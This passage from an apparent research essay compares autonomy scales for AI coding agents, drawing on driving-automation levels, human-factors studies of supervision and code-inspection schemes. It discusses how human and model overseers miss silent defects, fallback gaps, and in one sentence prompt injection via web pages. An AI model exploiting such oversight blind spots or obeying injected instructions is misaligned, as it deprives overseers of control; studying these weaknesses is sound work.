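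The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) bases its levels on the relationship between the person and the AI. In its 2024 guidance on machine learning, level 1 AI assists a person, level 2 AI works in a team with one, and level 3 AI is advanced automation that needs much less human involvement. The developer must also define the AI component's operational design domain, but these operating conditions are not part of the level. Although the guidance describes level 3, it covers only levels 1 and 2. In November 2025, EASA opened a consultation on its first regulatory proposal for AI in aviation.

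### The five cases under the driving questions

A coding agent's version of steering is choosing and running commands, and its version of watching the road is reading the results and responding to problems.

| Case | Who runs the job? | Who watches and responds? | Who takes over? | What are the stated limits? | Closest driving level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Nightly pipeline | Script and model | Script, using the tests | Nobody | One project and a fixed procedure | 4, if it always stops safely |
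| 2. Loop with approval | Model, after approval | Person | Person | None beyond the sandbox | 2 |
| 3. Loop without approval | Model | Depends on the user's instructions | Unspecified | None beyond the sandbox | 2, 3 or 4 |
| 4. Loop with a stronger model | Model | Depends on the user's instructions | Unspecified | None beyond the sandbox | 2, 3 or 4 |
| 5. Orchestrator | Orchestrator and sub-agents | Agents and reviewing model | Nobody | None beyond the sandbox | 4, if it can stop safely |

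The pipeline in case 1 resembles the airport shuttle. It follows a fixed route, and if the tests fail, it leaves the main version unchanged. But it can detect trouble only through the tests, so it would merge a patch that passed them but broke the payment system.

Case 2 is closest to level 2, since a person watches throughout and corrects the agent. But a level 2 car steers until the driver intervenes, while this agent waits for permission before every command, and J3016 has no level for systems that need approval before they act.

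Case 3 has no single level because its configuration, with approval prompts turned off, does not specify the user's role. SAE determines roles from both the design and the instructions to the user. If the vendor tells users to watch the run and correct it, the feature is at level 2. If users can do something else but must take over on request, it is at level 3. If they can leave because the agent can always reach a safe stop, it is at level 4. The same question arises in Case 4, which uses a better model.

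In case 5, the reviewing model is part of the automation, so the system monitors itself. Continuing after the reviewer blocks an action is not a fallback. Claude Code's interactive sessions, which return to a person after repeated blocks, are closer to level 3. Borrowed level numbers can obscure such differences. *Data Agents* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026) models its scale for database agents on J3016, but humans supervise at its level 3, as they would at level 2 in a car.

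The driving questions also leave out who plans the work. J3016 excludes the choice of destination and route from the driving task. A coding agent's user might set only the goal and let the agent plan how to reach it, so the driving levels, like the older scales, don't cover who sets the subgoals.

### Operating conditions for a command line

A developer's operating conditions for the failing-test job might limit the agent to one repository, a machine without customer data, network access only to a package registry, changes to at most ten files, and two hours of work. The scaffold and sandbox could enforce most of these limits, for example by counting the changed files and refusing an eleventh. By analogy with levels 3 and 4, the agent should refuse to start if the conditions do not hold. This requirement is usable because an outsider could test it.

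Other conditions, such as a clear request and tests good enough to catch a wrong fix, are much harder to enforce. They matter to a coding agent as much as snow matters to a car, but there is no sensor for them. At levels 3 and 4, the automation determines when it has left its operating conditions. If the scaffold leaves this judgement to the model, a model that has misunderstood the task must detect its own mistake.

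Internet access adds to the problem, since any web page might contain an attacker's instructions to the agent. A command line also lets the agent go beyond its original tools. Cihon and colleagues note that executing code permits arbitrary actions, so the agent could write and run a program for a job nobody anticipated. For such an agent, limits on which files, accounts and addresses it can reach would be more reliable than a list of permitted activities. Luo and colleagues consider defining "safe operating regions" an important challenge for agents that can change data by themselves.

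### A safe stop halfway through a migration

Suppose the repair requires a database migration, which changes the structure of stored data. The agent must split full names into first names and surnames for a million customers, and an error occurs after 500,000. A car parked on the shoulder can usually stay there safely, but stopping the agent here could leave half the records in the old format and half in the new one, with no version of the software able to read them all. Luo and colleagues warn that errors in data work can spread silently to later stages, so further harm could follow.

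The agent could finish the migration, undo it, or block further changes until someone investigates. Many databases can group changes into a transaction, in which either all the changes take effect or none do. A transaction provides a safe stop if the whole job happens inside one database, but it cannot retract emails the agent has already sent to customers or reverse changes in another company's system.

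J3016 allows the safest stop to depend on the state of the vehicle and its surroundings. Before a job starts, an agent's developer could specify a stable state for each stage, such as the last completed batch or a backup, and test that the system can return to it. If a stage has no such state, the developer could require a person to supervise it.

The limits on turns and spending in current scaffolds do not meet this requirement by themselves, because they can end a run at any point, like a car that stops in its lane. The fallback must also work when the model stops working. If the vendor's service fails during the migration, the agent cannot undo its changes, so the database or other software must undo them.

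### Fallback when nobody is watching

Level 3 needs a qualified person who can take over on request. Cases 1 and 5 have no such person. A developer could put an engineer on call, much like the remote fallback-ready user in J3016. Level 3 could be more practical for some agents than for cars, because a moving car leaves the person little time to respond, while an agent that has paused in a stable state might be able to wait until morning. But the engineer would still have to work out what the agent had done, which could mean reading hundreds of commands.

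Answering a system's question is different from taking over its task. When a driverless car cannot determine whether an object in its lane is safe to drive over, a remote assistant can identify it as an empty bag and tell the car to proceed, but the car still does all the driving. An agent that asks its user which of two libraries to use gets the same kind of help. A user who can answer that question but cannot repair a half-finished migration is not an adequate fallback.

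Relying on design intent is also a problem when nobody is watching the agent. A developer who starts an agent and goes home could still count as its fallback under the rule for the sleeping person in a level 3 car. A stronger rule would set a deadline for responding to the agent's requests and require the agent to return to its last stable state if nobody answers. If the agent can do this in all its operating conditions, it no longer needs a person as its fallback and fits level 4.

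A fallback starts only if something detects the failure. A coding agent can merge a fix that passes every test but produces wrong invoices a month later. The run would end normally, without any request for help, so the fallback would never start.

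## Whether levels of automation predict performance

If an agent merges a fix that produces wrong invoices and no software detects the error, a person has to catch it. An agent's level would be very useful if it indicated how likely that person was to succeed. Many human factors researchers think the level does indicate this, at least roughly. They expect more automation to improve results and reduce workload while it works, but to make matters worse when it fails, because people have lost track of the situation. They call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder.

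In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* ("DOA" stands for degree of automation), Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues use the example of a system that helps surgeons orient themselves during an operation. Surgeons should work faster and more accurately with a more automated version, but an error by the system should do more harm. For a coding agent, the lumberjack effect would mean that turning off the approval prompts, which changes case 2 into case 3, saves work most of the time but makes the occasional failure worse.

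### Bainbridge's ironies

This reasoning predates Kaber and Endsley's work by years. It goes back at least to *Ironies of Automation* (1983) by Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist who studied operators of industrial plants. Designers often see the operator as unreliable and try to remove them. Bainbridge pointed out that this leaves the operator with the tasks the designers could not automate, usually watching the system and taking over when something goes wrong.

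Taking over is hard because skills fade without practice, and the operator needs more skill than usual when the plant is behaving strangely. The operator also needs to know the plant's current state. Operators who ran a plant by hand would come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone who has to act quickly after an alarm can't do this, and neither can a programmer called about a half-finished database migration.

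Watching is no easier, because even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens. Making them write a log doesn't help much, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. If the computer has the job because it decides faster and takes more into account, the operator cannot check its decisions as it makes them and can only judge whether they seem acceptable.

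Bainbridge suggested alarms, regular practice on simulators, and automation whose failures are obvious. She added that the most successful systems might need the most operator training, because their operators rarely get to practise.

Her paper explains why people who only watch perform badly, but it does not compare levels of automation. In her examples, an operator either runs the process or supervises it, so a designer cannot use the paper to judge whether level 6 is riskier than level 5.

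### Eighteen experiments in one ranking

Onnasch, Wickens and two co-authors looked for a gradient of this kind in a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments, each comparing at least two degrees of automation. They counted one system as more automated than another if it had a higher level within one of Parasuraman and colleagues' four stages, automated a later stage, or automated more stages. They had no rule for comparing a high level at an early stage with a low level at a later one, but none of the experiments required one.

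They then ranked the conditions in each experiment twice, once by degree of automation and once by outcome. Conditions got different outcome ranks only if the difference between them was statistically significant. If one condition out of three beat the other two, and those two did not differ significantly, the winner got rank 3 and the others shared rank 1.5. Finally, they calculated Kendall's tau for each experiment and averaged it across experiments. Tau is a correlation between rankings that is +1 when they agree completely and −1 when one reverses the other.

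| Outcome | Experiments | Average correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Main task while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Main task by hand after the automation broke down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload, as participants rated it | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness, or knowing what is going on | 11 | −0.29 |

All four averages are in the direction the lumberjack effect predicts, although the workload average narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance. The results of individual experiments were much less consistent. Awareness fell with more automation in five of the eleven, did not change in four, and rose in two. One of those two was Endsley and Kaber's 1999 simulation, the source of their ten levels. Participants in that simulation also reported more workload at higher levels.

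The method also discards the size of every effect. A correlation of +0.51 means that more automation tended to go with better routine results, but the improvement could be large or tiny. Nobody could use these numbers to calculate what a company would lose by moving an agent up one level.

The correlations were most striking in six experiments where the automation moved from analysing information to choosing actions, at +0.68 for routine work and −0.90 for work after a breakdown. The researchers suggested that people remember the situation better when they choose actions themselves, and advised designers who worry about breakdowns to keep people involved in choosing. But going by the values for individual experiments, only two of the six measured performance after a breakdown, so the −0.90 is a weak basis for a design rule.

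"Breakdown" in these experiments also covers only cases where the automation stopped altogether and the participant had to do the task by hand, as a programmer would if the model's vendor had an outage. It does not cover an agent that merges a plausible but wrong fix, because that agent never hands the task back to the programmer. The awareness measure is closer to this case because it included errors such as following incorrect advice without noticing.

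### Licensed operators in a nuclear simulator

In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* (2018), Jamieson and Skraaning objected that only four of the 18 experiments had used anyone other than students. More automation improved routine performance in one of those four, with airline pilots, worsened it in another, with military personnel working outside their expertise, and made no difference in the other two. Jamieson and Skraaning accepted that levels might predict performance in simple work that a student can learn in a few hours, but saw little evidence that they do so in complex work.

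*The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) reports an experiment in which licensed crews worked through realistic procedures in a full-scope simulator of a nuclear power plant. Each of the eight crews worked manually and with three degrees of help from a computerised procedure system. In every scenario, a crew tested the plant's pressure relief system by opening and closing 16 pilot valves, and one relief valve stuck open. Later disturbances made the stuck valve dangerous, and the crew had to close another valve quickly to avoid losing coolant.

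The crews' situation awareness rose with the degree of automation, contrary to the prediction. The experiment detected no effect on workload or on how well the crews handled the failure.

Wickens and colleagues replied that this was not a proper test, because a valve in the plant failed while the procedure system kept working. A working system that helps people manage faults could well make them better at it. The experiment also did not measure routine performance, so it could not show a trade-off between performance in routine work and during failures. With eight crews, it might also have missed a real difference.

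Wickens and colleagues also doubted the awareness measure. Operators rated how important various readings had been after each scenario, but an operator can know that a valve matters without knowing whether it is open. When asked directly, the operators did report more trouble with being out of the loop at higher degrees of automation, and Wickens and colleagues thought Jamieson and Skraaning had given this too little weight.

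In *The Harder They Fall* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning stood by their conclusion. They acknowledged that the original analysis may have lacked statistical power and added data from two more scenarios in the same series. They again found no effect on response time or task performance, this time with a 94% chance of detecting an effect of the size they assumed. This addresses much of the complaint about power, but the experiment still lacks a measure of routine performance, so it tests only half of the trade-off.

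### What counts as a failure

Skraaning and Jamieson began the latest round of debate with *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024), where they argued that researchers defined failure either too narrowly or too broadly. They reviewed three aviation safety events that did not fit the narrow definition. For example, automation can work exactly as programmed on data from a faulty sensor. The stuck valve in their own study had a similar effect because it kept the procedure system from moving to its next step.

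Fifteen commentaries followed. In hers, Endsley agreed with Skraaning and Jamieson that the valve was a relevant kind of failure, rejecting one of the main objections to their experiment. But she sided with Wickens and colleagues on the rest. She added that the crews had no competing tasks, and that after the first stuck valve they would hardly have been surprised by the next. She also listed 26 aviation accidents and incidents involving automation. By her count, 58% involved crews who were out of the loop or had lost awareness of the situation.

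The list shows that experienced professionals can lose track of automated systems, sometimes with terrible results. It cannot show that the risk rises with the level of automation, because it leaves out the flights on which the same automation caused no trouble or prevented an accident.

Endsley also argued that the lumberjack effect is probabilistic. More automation makes failures of awareness more likely, to a degree that depends on competing tasks, training, how clearly the displays show what the automation is doing, and other factors. Skraaning and Jamieson answered that the model's predictions are universal, so its defenders should either confirm them in realistic settings or change the model. They also rejected the point about distraction, because their operators had been diagnosing several problems in parallel.

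The two sides still disagree strongly about the theory, but their positions differ less in practice. If training, displays and competing tasks matter as much as Endsley thinks, a level of automation doesn't predict much about performance without those details. The laboratory results are still a reasonable default for inexperienced people doing simple tasks. For experts, there are too few realistic experiments to confirm or rule out the effect.

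### The case against a single ladder

*The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), a report by the Defense Science Board, which advises the US Secretary of Defense, urged the Department of Defense to abandon levels of autonomy. The board's task force had reviewed many studies of such levels and considered them unhelpful to designers, even counterproductive, because they drew attention to the computer and away from its collaboration with the operator. A system can also be at several levels at once. For example, an unmanned aircraft might follow its route unaided while a person decides where to point its sensors.

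The board proposed that designers examine a system from three directions:

- which people in the chain of command, from the vehicle's operator to the mission commander, share each function with the computer
- how that division changes during a mission
- what the design sacrifices to gain something else.

One of its trade-offs is between efficiency and thoroughness in planning, with the risk that a system gets locked into the wrong plan. This trade-off is a better description than "level 5" of the agent that replaces a date-handling library by running 200 commands, each approved individually.

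Several airlines reached a similar view, according to a 2013 report by a US aviation working group that Jamieson and Skraaning quote. Their policies at first defined levels of automation as a strict hierarchy, but after using them, the airlines concluded that no such hierarchy existed. Pilots switch the autopilot, the automatic throttle and other features on and off independently, and many of the combinations have no natural order. The airlines changed their policies to let pilots use whatever combination suited the situation. At a 2014 workshop on automating oil drilling, nobody said yes when a speaker asked whether anyone there found levels useful.

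Coding agents have the same kind of independent settings. A user can allow edits but not network access, or network access but not merging, and neither combination is clearly the higher level. The meta-analysis could rank its 18 experiments only because none of them contained a comparison like this.

Johnson, Bradshaw and Feltovich propose to start from how people and machines depend on each other. In their method, interdependence analysis, the designer identifies who could do each task in a job and who could help. The designer then makes sure that each side can see what the other is doing (observability), anticipate what it will do next (predictability) and influence it (directability). In case 3, the user can read the log and interrupt the run, but will not anticipate that the agent will replace the library unless the agent announces its plan. Such an announcement would make the agent easier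 to supervise without changing its level.

Kaber shares some of the critics' doubts about the evidence but still defends levels of automation. According to Jamieson and Skraaning, he finds them handy and considers them the best thing human factors researchers can currently offer designers. He would try refining them before discarding them, and cites their adoption by SAE International as a sign that they are useful. Wickens (2017) argues in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After* that changes to the trade-off model could address some of Kaber's concerns.

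Jamieson and Skraaning respond that the lack of a replacement is no reason to trust a model that predicts badly. That seems right when safety depends on the prediction. SAE's adoption of levels does not change this, since a shared vocabulary can succeed without predicting how people will perform.

### People supervising language model agents

Experiments with language model agents have begun to show how supervision fails. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) describes a controlled study in which 36 people oversaw a coding agent whose work could contain silent defects, which produce no error message. The participants stayed attentive, running tests and inspecting the output, but they never produced the evidence that would have exposed the defect, and some misread the evidence they had. Their success at finding defects varied substantially from task to task, while their confidence stayed about the same.

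Unlike Bainbridge's operators, who failed because they had too little to do, these participants had plenty to do but did the wrong things. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes their checks as generic. For the agent that breaks the invoices, rerunning the existing tests would be a generic check, while working out one customer's bill by hand and comparing it with the program's answer could reveal the fault. Keeping people busy with approval prompts would not teach them to check this way.

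According to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), experienced developers also take shortcuts. They treat an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do, and they assume that code is correct if it passes its unit tests, which check small parts of a program separately. These shortcuts save time, but they fail when the agent departs from its plan or the tests miss a fault.

*Looks Fine to Me* found differences between tasks, so it cannot show what changing the level would do. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) comes closer. It studies manipulative web design, such as pages that steer people into unintended choices. Each participant completed eight tasks alone and eight while overseeing Operator, OpenAI's agent for using websites. Letting the playback of the agent's actions continue counted as approval, and skipping counted as disagreement. This resembles level 6 of the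 ten-level scale, where the computer goes ahead unless the person objects. The researchers chose the strongest agent available so that participants would not merely be correcting an obviously weak one.

This design compares working alone with one form of supervision, so it cannot show how performance changes across several levels. A direct experiment would give people the same agent, the same failing test and the same planted fault, and vary only the approval setting. It would also have to measure noticing an error separately from dealing with it. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) concentrates on the first of these, examining how people locate and define errors in the work of agents that use a computer.

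Systems that look alike can also need different amounts of supervision, and neither an autonomy level nor a benchmark score would show the difference. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same 76% reliability target, one needed 39.2% human review and the other 29.6%, so the first needed about a third more.

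### What an agent's level allows one to predict

The change from case 2 to case 3 is the clearest comparison among the five configurations. Case 3 has at least as much automation at every stage, so it would rank as more automated in the meta-analysis. The meta-analysis's findings would then predict better routine results, less work for the user, and worse handling of failures. The reduction in work is almost certain, because the user no longer has to approve 40 commands. The worse handling of failures is much less certain, because most of the evidence for it comes from laboratory studies of students whose automation stopped working, and people supervising coding agents usually face a different kind of failure.

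The approval prompts may also protect awareness less than the level suggests. In case 2, the model chooses the command and the user only accepts or refuses it. If people stay aware of a situation by choosing actions themselves, as the meta-analysis suggested, much of the loss of awareness could occur while the prompts are still on. A user who reads the failing test, forms a theory of the fault and compares it with the agent's might keep more awareness than one who approves every command, and could do so at either level.

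Cases 1, 3, 4 and 5 have the same four-stage profile, so their levels predict no difference between them. Yet replacing Model A with Model B could change the user's behaviour considerably. Bainbridge expected operators to stop monitoring automation effectively once it had worked acceptably for a long time. Model B would make fewer mistakes, but its user might catch a smaller share of them, so the company's product could end up with more or fewer faults. If Model A makes 20 serious mistakes a year and the user catches 15, five remain, but if Model B makes eight and the user catches two, six remain.

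In cases 1 and 5, nobody is present, so there is nobody whose awareness could decline. If an on-call engineer has to repair the damage, their chances of success depend on the quality of the logs, how well they know the project and how much time they have. None of these factors is part of the level.

The user's experience also matters, and it can vary among customers of the same product at the same level. Someone who has never programmed and asks an agent to build a website is more like the students in the laboratory than like a licensed reactor crew, so the lumberjack effect is a more plausible concern for that person than for a senior engineer.

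A higher level therefore gives a developer reason to test supervision, but only the test can show how well people supervise the agent. The developer could plant faults in the agent's work, give it to typical users under the intended approval setting, and count how many faults they find. A regulator could ask for those results. Approval prompts on every command show that a person had the opportunity to stop a harmful action, but *Looks Fine to Me* gives good reason to doubt that the person would have recognised the action as harmful.

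## Judging autonomy by the parts of the scaffold

A structural definition treats autonomy as a property of the agent's code, so an inspector can determine the level by reading the code. This avoids testing how well people supervise the agent, which takes participants, planted faults and time. Under this definition, two systems with the same code, tools, permissions and settings have the same autonomy, regardless of who uses them or how well the systems work. The model's name does not count as a setting, so replacing the model does not change the level.

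The definition leaves open how to rank these facts, and researchers disagree even about whether tools affect autonomy. Cihon and colleagues rate an agent as more autonomous if it can run arbitrary code. Stein, who co-wrote that paper, argues in *How are AI agents used?* (2026) that autonomy depends on how developers configure a system, and that tools determine a separate property, its "action space". The background agent that has only a calculator is highly autonomous by Stein's 2026 account, but would score lower under Cihon and colleagues' approach because its actions are limited.

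### Ladders of control flow

LangChain, a company that makes tools for building agents, defines an agent in *What is an agent?* as a system that uses a language model to "decide the control flow of an application", meaning the order in which its steps run. A system is more agentic the more the model decides. Ou (2026), in *What is an AI agent?*, describes LangChain's six levels by asking who decides the output of each step, who decides which step comes next, and who decides which steps are available.

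At the lowest level, programmers write all the logic by hand. At the next level, a single model call produces the output of one step, and in a chain the model produces the output of several steps in a fixed order. In a router, the model also chooses which step comes next. In a state machine, it keeps choosing steps and can loop until it decides the job is finished. At the highest level, the model adds to the available steps by building tools and saving them. Ou's example is Voyager, an agent that learned skills in the game Minecraft and reused them.

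On LangChain's ladder, case 1, the nightly pipeline, is a chain. Case 2, the loop with approval, is at least a state machine, and so are the other three cases. This places case 1 below case 2, the reverse of their order on the ten-level scale. Approval doesn't affect a system's position on the ladder, so cases 2 and 3 share a rung.

Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, use a similar ladder with five rungs.

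| Rung | What the model determines | Who is in control |
|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Nothing about the program's flow | Human |
| Router | Which path the program takes | Human decides how functions work, system decides when they run |
| Tool call | Which function runs, and with what inputs | Human decides what functions do, system decides how they run |
| Multi-step agent | Whether to continue, and what to do next | Human decides what functions exist, system decides which to run, when and how |
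| Fully autonomous agent | New code, which it writes and runs | System |

Mitchell and colleagues oppose the top level mainly for security and safety reasons. At the first four levels, developers control the code an agent can use, so they can, for example, block communication with third parties. An agent that writes and runs new code could cause breaches that its developers did not foresee. Mitchell and colleagues reviewed products, surveys and research for the benefits and risks of each level, and found harms but no clear benefit from full autonomy. They prefer agents that leave people some control.

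The top rung is hard to identify, partly because the paper describes it in two ways. In the ladder, an agent reaches it by creating and running code. Elsewhere, a fully autonomous agent does so "beyond predefined constraints". Any agent with a command line meets the first description, including case 2, where a person approves every command. None of the five cases clearly meets the second, because they all run in a sandbox, which can block network access whatever code the model writes. The ladder's sample code for the top rung has only two fixed steps, creating the code and executing it. Taken literally, it fits the nightly pipeline, where the model writes a patch and the pipeline then runs the patched code in the tests.

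So the argument is strongest against agents without a sandbox or other outside limits.

### Inspecting the code

Cihon and colleagues replace the single scale of autonomy with five attributes. Two of them, actions and environment, concern the agent's possible impact. The other three, orchestration, human involvement and observability, concern oversight. Each attribute has three ranks, and an inspector assigns one by looking for particular settings in the code. The researchers developed the method on AutoGen, an open-source framework for building agents and teams of agents.

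| Attribute | Lower autonomy | Middle | Higher autonomy | What the inspector checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | Conversation only | Specific tools | Arbitrary code | Whether `code_execution_config` is off, and whether the instructions tell the model to execute functions |
| Environment | Limited internet, memory and computing | A container that protects the host machine | Internet and host machine both open | `use_docker` and `browser_config` |
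| Orchestration | Fixed sequence | Flexible, with a limit | No limit | The maximum number of rounds or automatic replies |
| Human in the loop | Always consults the user | Consults the user about when to stop | Never consults the user | `human_input_mode`: ALWAYS, TERMINATE or NEVER |
| Observability | Dashboard or explanations for the user | Logs | No logs | Code for displays, logging or tracing |

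The settings make most of these checks quick. An agent gets the higher rank for human involvement if the developer has set `human_input_mode` to NEVER, and the higher rank for orchestration if the code has no limit on rounds or replies.

Cihon and colleagues left out three important factors because they depend on the model or on how people deploy the system: how specific the agent's goals are, how it interacts with other agents, and what happens when it fails. Fallback therefore has no effect on the score, although the driving levels treat it as essential.

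### The pilot and its raters

Three researchers inspected ten AutoGen applications and agreed on a final rank for each attribute.

| Attribute | Lower | Middle | Higher | Agreement between raters (kappa) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | 0 | 2 | 8 | 0.30 |
| Environment | 1 | 2 | 7 | 0.60 |
| Orchestration | 2 | 5 | 3 | 0.67 |
| Human in the loop | 2 | 1 | 7 | 0.65 |
| Observability | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0.47 |

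Most of the applications could run arbitrary code and never consulted a user. Developers mostly kept AutoGen's default settings, which suggests that the people who set a framework's defaults have a lot of influence over how autonomous its agents are. One application, Composio, consistently overrode the default that runs code inside a container.

Overall agreement was 0.64 on Fleiss' kappa, which measures how far raters agree beyond what chance would produce. If *P* is the share of rater pairs that agree, and *Pₑ* is the share that would agree if the raters assigned ranks at random in the same overall proportions, then

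κ = (*P* − *Pₑ*) / (1 − *Pₑ*).

Fleiss' kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. Values above about 0.6 are commonly called "substantial". The measure ignores the order of the ranks, so a disagreement between "lower" and "higher" counts the same as one between "lower" and "middle".

The low kappa for actions, 0.30, may come partly from the choice of applications. If the raters' individual scores had the same split as the final ranks, with 80% at higher and 20% at middle, two raters scoring at random would agree 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). A kappa of 0.30 would then mean that the actual raters agreed about 78% of the time. The same calculation for orchestration gives 38% agreement by chance and about 80% actual agreement. On these assumptions, the raters agreed almost as often about actions as about orchestration, but their agreement about actions was less informative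 because most applications had the same rank.

Inspectors could disagree about whether an agent can run arbitrary code, even though this is a question of fact and greatly affects the harm the agent could do. If a rule placed extra duties on developers of higher-ranked agents, a developer's duties could depend on who inspected the code. Cihon and colleagues attribute the difficulty to developers who write custom tools or add a second framework, because an AutoGen setting is then not enough to determine what the application can do.

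Teams of agents were also a problem to score. In both Dream Team and GraphRAG, one sub-agent consults a person and the others run without one. The scoring guide assigns such mixtures to the middle rank, but Dream Team received the higher rank and GraphRAG the lower one.

Stein has since done some of this work at a much larger scale. He collected 177,436 tools that developers had published for the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting agents to outside services, and had a language model classify them. Human raters agreed well with the model (a kappa of 0.7) on whether a tool only reads, helps with reasoning, or changes something outside the agent. They agreed much less (0.3) on whether a tool gives access to a narrow environment, such as one company's service, or an open one, such as the web. Tools that change something rose from 27% of downloads in November 2024 to 65% in February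 2026. Downloads measure which tools developers installed, not which ones their agents used.

### The five cases on five attributes

For the scores below, we assume that every scaffold keeps a log and sets no limit on turns. We also assume that the shared sandbox protects the host machine but lets the agent merge changes into the project.

| Case | Actions | Environment | Orchestration | Human in the loop | Observability |
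|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Nightly pipeline | Middle | Middle | Lower | Higher | Middle |
| 2. Loop with approval | Higher | Middle | Higher | Lower | Middle |
| 3. Loop without approval | Higher | Middle | Higher | Higher | Middle |
| 4. Loop with a stronger model | Higher | Middle | Higher | Higher | Middle |
| 5. Orchestrator | Higher | Middle | Higher | Higher | Middle |

Several of these ranks are debatable. The pipeline's script performs only specific actions, but one of those actions is testing code the model wrote. An inspector could also give case 2 the lower rank for observability, because its approval prompts show the user every command.

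Cases 3 and 4 have to score the same because only the model differs. Case 5 also gets this score, although its code is quite different, with sub-agents and a reviewing model. Three ranks are too coarse to reflect the sub-agents, and the reviewing model makes no difference because, as on the ten-level scale, it is not a person.

The profile shows why cases 1 and 2 were hard to compare. The pipeline is less autonomous in its actions and orchestration but more autonomous in running without a person. Case 3 is at least as autonomous as either on every attribute, so it ranks above both however the attributes are weighted.

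Adding up the ranks cannot settle the order of cases 1 and 2, because the ranks are ordinal and do not fix how many points each gets. With 1, 2 and 3 points for lower, middle and higher, case 2 gets 11 and case 1 gets 10. If human involvement instead scores 1, 3 and 5, its ranks keep their order, but case 1 gets 12 and case 2 gets 11. Justifying a total would require a reason for how heavily to weigh running arbitrary code against missing approvals, and the scaffold's code does not provide one.

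In *Balancing Autonomy and Alignment*, Händler (2023) rates 12 aspects of a multi-agent system separately instead of combining them into a total. They cover how the system manages tasks, what agents it consists of, how they collaborate, and how they use tools and data. Each aspect is static, adaptive or self-organising. This might separate case 5 from case 3, but the resulting description is too long to put on a label.

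### How varied real scaffolds are

Rombaut's study of 13 coding agents shows how much a short scale has to leave out. He compared their source code along 12 dimensions and concluded that the agents lie on "spectra" rather than falling into types. Eleven of the 13 combine several kinds of control. AutoCodeRover, for example, moves through fixed stages, but within a stage the model can repeatedly choose searches and read the results. In Moatless Tools, one setting determines whether the agent follows a single sequence of steps or explores a tree of alternatives and returns to the more promising branches.

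*Dissecting the SWE-Bench Leaderboards* (2025) sorts software repair systems into three groups: those that follow a fixed sequence, those that allow some choice within a human-written sequence, and those whose sequence emerges as the system runs. AutoCodeRover fits the middle group reasonably well. Aider is harder to classify because the user controls its outer loop, but within each round the scaffold runs checks and sends any errors back to the model, up to a set number of times.

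Counting tools doesn't work much better. A model in mini-swe-agent can complete a whole repair with a single command line tool, while AutoCodeRover's eight search tools don't let the model change anything. In one version of Agentless, the model has an editing tool that always reports success. The scaffold collects the requested edits and applies them later.

Inspecting code at this depth is feasible but laborious. Rombaut used language models to help trace the code, then checked 296 of his claims against the code. He confirmed 267, corrected 19, and accepted the other 10 as minor simplifications. Because he checked his own claims, the result is weaker evidence than a second inspector's check would be.

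### More freedom, not always better results

An agent on a higher rung does not necessarily do the job better. *Agentless* (2024) presents a pipeline similar to case 1. The pipeline got the best result of any open-source system at the time on SWE-bench Lite, a set of real bugs from open-source Python projects, and its cost was low.

Later evidence suggests that this depends on the task. *OmniCode* (2026) compares SWE-agent, in which the model picks the next step, with Aider, which it classifies as a pipeline. SWE-agent did better at fixing Python bugs, writing tests and responding to code reviews. The gap was wide in C++, where the work may need more rounds of compiling, running and correcting. Aider stayed competitive on simpler tasks. But the two differ in much more than control flow, so the comparison cannot show which difference mattered.

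*Learning to Construct Practical Agentic Systems* (2026) has a cleaner design because it gives a fixed workflow and a free loop the same tools and model. It finds that the free loop uses extra computation, an "agentic tax". Ou, whose company sells agent software, also advises developers to use a fixed workflow unless the program has to choose its steps while running.

In the failing-test job, the pipeline in case 1 could therefore do as well on routine faults as the loop in case 3, despite being on a lower rung. A regulator would be wrong to assume that an agent on a low rung can't do much.

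### What inspection can and cannot settle

Code inspection has advantages for someone deciding whether to release an agent. It cannot cause harm because nobody runs the agent. It costs less than running the agent on realistic tasks, and a developer can do it early enough to change the design. Inspectors can also apply the same checks to many agents, which would suit a regulator with a small staff if it can get the code. Rombaut had to leave out Claude Code and several other commercial products because their makers do not publish readable source code.

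Cihon and colleagues acknowledge that the method cannot reveal behaviour that emerges only in use, the effect of a user's corrections, or how an agent's actions change its surroundings and so its later choices. Dependence on outside data and services is also easy to overlook. The scaffold's structure can also change during a run. For example, Codex CLI rebuilds the list of available tools before every call to the model, and the model can request wider access to the sandbox partway through a session. An inspector would therefore have to score both the access the agent starts with and the most it could obtain.

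Approval poses the hardest problem. Cihon and colleagues ask whether an agent that needs approval only after trying several search tools is more or less autonomous than one that needs it after every mouse click. They suggest the answer may depend on which kinds of action require approval. Their three ranks are based roughly on how often the agent consults a person, so an agent that needs approval after every click gets the lowest score.

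How often an agent asks for approval can be a misleading measure of its autonomy. The user who approved 200 commands one by one never got a chance to reject the new date-handling library. A user who is asked to approve a plan that names the library does get that chance, even if the agent then runs all 200 commands without asking. The agent that asks about every command has less autonomy in acting, but it may have more in deciding what to do.

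An inspector could record what the user has to approve at each prompt, such as a click, a file change, a merge or a whole plan. The permission rules contain much of this information. They can force the agent to show a plan before it starts, but they cannot ensure that the plan mentions the library.

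## Judging autonomy by the role left to the user

Role-based definitions rank agents by the job left to the user. Approving a plan is a different job from approving 200 separate commands, even if the same software does the work. Feng and colleagues define autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without user involvement. The user is whoever makes the initial request, either a person or another AI agent.

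### Five roles for one request

Feng and colleagues illustrate their five levels by giving the same agent the same request at each level. The agent can browse the web, run code, write documents and operate a computer that it shares with the user. The user wants to understand how generative AI has affected the US economy since ChatGPT's release in 2022.

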